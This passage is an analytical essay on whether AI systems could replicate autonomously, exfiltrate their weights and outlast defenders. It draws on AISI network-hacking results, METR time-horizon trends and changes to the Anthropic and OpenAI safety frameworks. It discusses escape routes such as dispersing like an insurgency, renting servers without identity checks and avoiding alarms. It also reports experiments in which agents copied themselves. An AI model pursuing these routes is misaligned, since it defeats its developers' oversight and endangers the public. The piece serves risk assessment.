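Finally, an AI that stays inside its developer's network can skip the tasks most likely to be detected, such as sending its weights out. An AI too weak to survive on the internet might still do serious damage with the access its developer gave it. The developer is more likely than a stranger to notice the AI, but only if the developer is monitoring its own machines.

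These objections are stronger against the claim that a weak AI could not spread than against the claim that it could not survive a determined effort to remove it.

### A useful danger line or too low a bar

Safety researchers have disagreed for years about how useful autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is as a threshold for danger. Some think the threshold is too low, because renting computers and running a model on them takes the skills of a decent software engineer, while the more plausible disasters involve hacking at an expert or superhuman level. On this view, an AI could be capable of ARA and still be far from dangerous. It would also fall behind the leading companies' models unless it improved itself as fast as those companies improve them, with only a small part of their computing power. The more it did to catch up, the easier it would be to find.

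Others reply that a low bar is useful for ruling out danger, because an AI that can't keep itself running without human help is unlikely to pose much of a threat as an independent agent. Once an AI can do so, a moderate ability to train better successors might be enough to make the situation frightening, and testers can't easily show that a model lacks that ability. Supporters of this view also worry that if governments and companies agreed to slow AI development because the risks had grown too large, rogue AIs would not be part of the agreement. One participant in the debate guessed that rogue AIs might make a slowdown 20% less likely to work.

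The sceptics answer that a world able to agree on such a slowdown could also cut off the rogue AIs' computing power. Their opponents doubt that this would be easy, because graphics processors are scattered across many countries and an AI could pay people to buy them in shops or set up small data centres in ordinary office buildings. One participant in the discussion reported renting three servers, each with eight top-end processors, the week before without any identity check. The AI could also work as dozens of separate groups with different methods, like an insurgency, so that finding one would not expose the rest.

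Even the people who made these points did not expect rogue AIs to acquire 5% of the world's graphics processors, or to be able to take over through these skills alone. They argued only that AIs of roughly human ability might be hard to shut down completely. That is compatible with the sceptics' view that passing the test is weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. The test is most useful for reassurance, but it can't reassure anyone once models pass it, and they are close to passing many of its parts.

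### Copying onto undefended machines

"Capable enough" can mean at least four things. An AI might be able to copy itself onto undefended machines, take its own weights out of a developer's servers, outlast defenders, or cause a catastrophe. These abilities require different skills, so an AI may gain them at different times.

Open-weight models can already copy themselves onto undefended machines. The Fudan agents used access that the researchers gave them, and Palisade's Qwen agents broke in through an easily exploited flaw. The models in the first Fudan study ranked well below the leading models of their time and were not near human level at running servers. The argument is therefore wrong if "capable enough" means able to copy itself onto an undefended machine. Copying onto weak household devices is harder, and it is not yet known whether Anthropic's forecast that small models will soon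 manage it is correct.

### Taking out its own weights

No agent is known to have taken its own weights from a developer. An agent that tried would probably have to get through a well-protected company network, and until recently there was little evidence that models could do that alone.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network the institute had built. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Unlike in its earlier networks, AISI left no weak path for models to find, so an agent had to discover a way in that the builders had missed.

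GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median time and cost were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that AISI had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". The improvement over Sol is clear, but with only 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could be as low as about 78%. At that rate, it would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time.

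The change was much smaller on separate challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the highest category, "elite". A moderate gain on separate challenges therefore accompanied a rise from zero to 100% success on a whole network. This is the steep rise the argument predicts, although failed attempts on that network carried no penalty for the agents.

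Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The head start matters less for an AI escaping from its developer than for an outside attacker, because an agent that works for its developer also begins with some access to the company's network. Safeguards may also be off, since OpenAI had switched some off for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

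The lack of a security team matters much more. A developer can watch its weights closely, and an agent that sets off an alarm may not get a second try. The agent would also need somewhere to send the weights. A 5-terabyte model, the size assumed earlier, would need at least 63 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each just to hold its weights.

GPT-6.2 Astra therefore probably has much of the hacking skill needed to steal its own weights. AISI's test doesn't show whether it could get past people watching for it, or keep such a large model running afterwards.

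### Outlasting defenders

The ability with the least direct evidence is surviving once people are looking for the copies. AISI acknowledged earlier in 2026 that its test networks had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. Irregular's tests include a set of 22 challenges, some of which involve avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once, but one success in several tries is not enough for a copy that has to stay hidden every day.

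The length of the tasks that models can complete gives some indirect evidence. METR measures this with the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when a model is expected to succeed at it half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026 update) reports that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks with answers that METR can check, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a similar trend for hacking. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months three months earlier.

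A time horizon of 27 hours does not mean that a model can work alone for 27 hours and then stops. It describes how hard a task is, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. To see what the figure might imply, suppose that outlasting defenders were a single task that would take a skilled person a month, or 160 working hours. Suppose also that a model is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of work. With a time horizon of H hours, its chance of success is then

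0.5^(160/H)

At 27 hours, the chance of success is 1.6%. It rises to 13% after one doubling, 36% after two, and 60% after three. If the trend continued, a model would go from almost certain failure to probable success in about 11 months.

But survival may not be one long task. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, and much of a copy's work might consist of short, routine jobs such as restarting after a crash or moving to another machine. Its survival would then depend on how rarely the model fails at short tasks. On the same assumption about failure, a model with a 27-hour time horizon would complete a 23-minute task 99% of the time. A copy that faced one such task a day and could not survive a failure would last about 100 days on average. METR does not publish time horizons for 99% reliability because measuring them would take many more tasks,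 so nobody knows whether models are that reliable.

The exact time horizons are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the time horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR has consistently misjudged how long the tasks take people. In that case, the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

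METR's tasks also have a clear goal and no opponent. In its original study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and hiding from people who change their methods as they learn is among the messiest. A current open-weight model could probably last for some time on machines that nobody maintains. But researchers have not shown that any model could keep a population of copies running against an organised effort to remove them, and the near-human-level argument is still plausible for that case.

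### Causing a catastrophe

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches "Critical", OpenAI's highest level of concern about hacking, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI warns that such a model could let a single actor cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems.

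In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for the upcoming Astra model. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra the rating at launch in November, and AISI thinks its own results support that rating for both Astra models. A model can therefore be nearly able to cause a catastrophe before it can survive on its own, and a person who used such a model to attack a power grid would not need it to escape.

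An escaped AI would have a harder job because it would have to keep a very capable model running long enough to do the damage. The models most likely to survive at present are small open-weight ones, which are much worse at hacking. If open-weight models continued to trail by six to seven months in hacking, one would match GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027, though probably not one small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. AISI cautioned that past gaps do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

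Causing severe harm also takes more than hacking skill. An attack on a power grid may require knowledge of that specific grid, and its engineers would work to restore it. GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's elite challenges. There is no good evidence that an escaped AI could cause a catastrophe today, but given the ratings from OpenAI and AISI, it is unwise to assume that an AI would have to match a skilled person at everything to cause one.

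### Where companies drew the line

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave replication a more prominent place in their earlier safety policies than in their later ones. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, required the stronger safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 for any model that showed several early signs of being able to replicate on its own.

The October 2024 version turned this trigger into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further, but the stronger safeguards would no longer be required automatically. One critic complained that Anthropic had not explained why it changed the threshold. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects that the new version did not discuss a model copying its own weights out, apart from noting that replication might deserve attention. The old policy had covered containment, meaning protection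 against both thieves and the model itself, while the new one covered only security against theft.

The change is easier to defend if replication is a low bar, since a company could then face expensive requirements for a model that poses little danger. But it also removed an early warning for the one case in which the model itself is the intruder. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy again, presenting version 3.0 in February as a way to keep what had worked and open its decisions to more scrutiny (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.3, the latest Anthropic had listed by July, took effect on May 26, 2026.

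Until April 2025, OpenAI treated replication as part of a category called "model autonomy". Its new framework split this category up and made AI self-improvement a "tracked category", meaning that OpenAI measures it for each major release and may have to add safeguards first. Replication became a "research category", which commits OpenAI only to studying the risk and developing better tests.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if there is a plausible route to severe harm, the ability can be measured, people could not have brought about the outcome with the tools of 2021, and the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that its account of how replication would lead to severe harm was not yet mature enough. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the framework, says that defending only against moves one can describe in detail is "doomed", especially for autonomous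 replication. Another critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomes the research categories but worries that models might undermine safeguards in ways that are hard to notice.

OpenAI's reason was fair in early 2025, when published experiments had mostly tested whether an AI could copy itself using access that researchers gave it. It is weaker now that several teams have tested breaking into computers and copying together. Whether this would lead to severe harm is still the least certain part of the argument, because nobody has shown that a population of copies could survive long enough to cause it.

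The framework also defines replication more narrowly than most of the 2026 experiments do. Its definition includes AIs that survive, copy themselves and commit crimes "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". An AI that spreads by hacking therefore falls under cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra is already at the highest level in that category, where OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. The research category covers only AIs that spread by other means, such as renting computers with money from fraud.

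Another research category, "long-range autonomy", may matter more in practice. It covers models that can carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. If such a model also reaches a high level in a tracked category, the framework calls for a report on OpenAI's safeguards against the model itself acting against people's wishes. GPT-6.2 Astra's unaided attacks on Zero Energy seem to closely fit the description of long-range autonomy. In its August statement on Astra, OpenAI still used the 2025 framework's wording for the Critical level.
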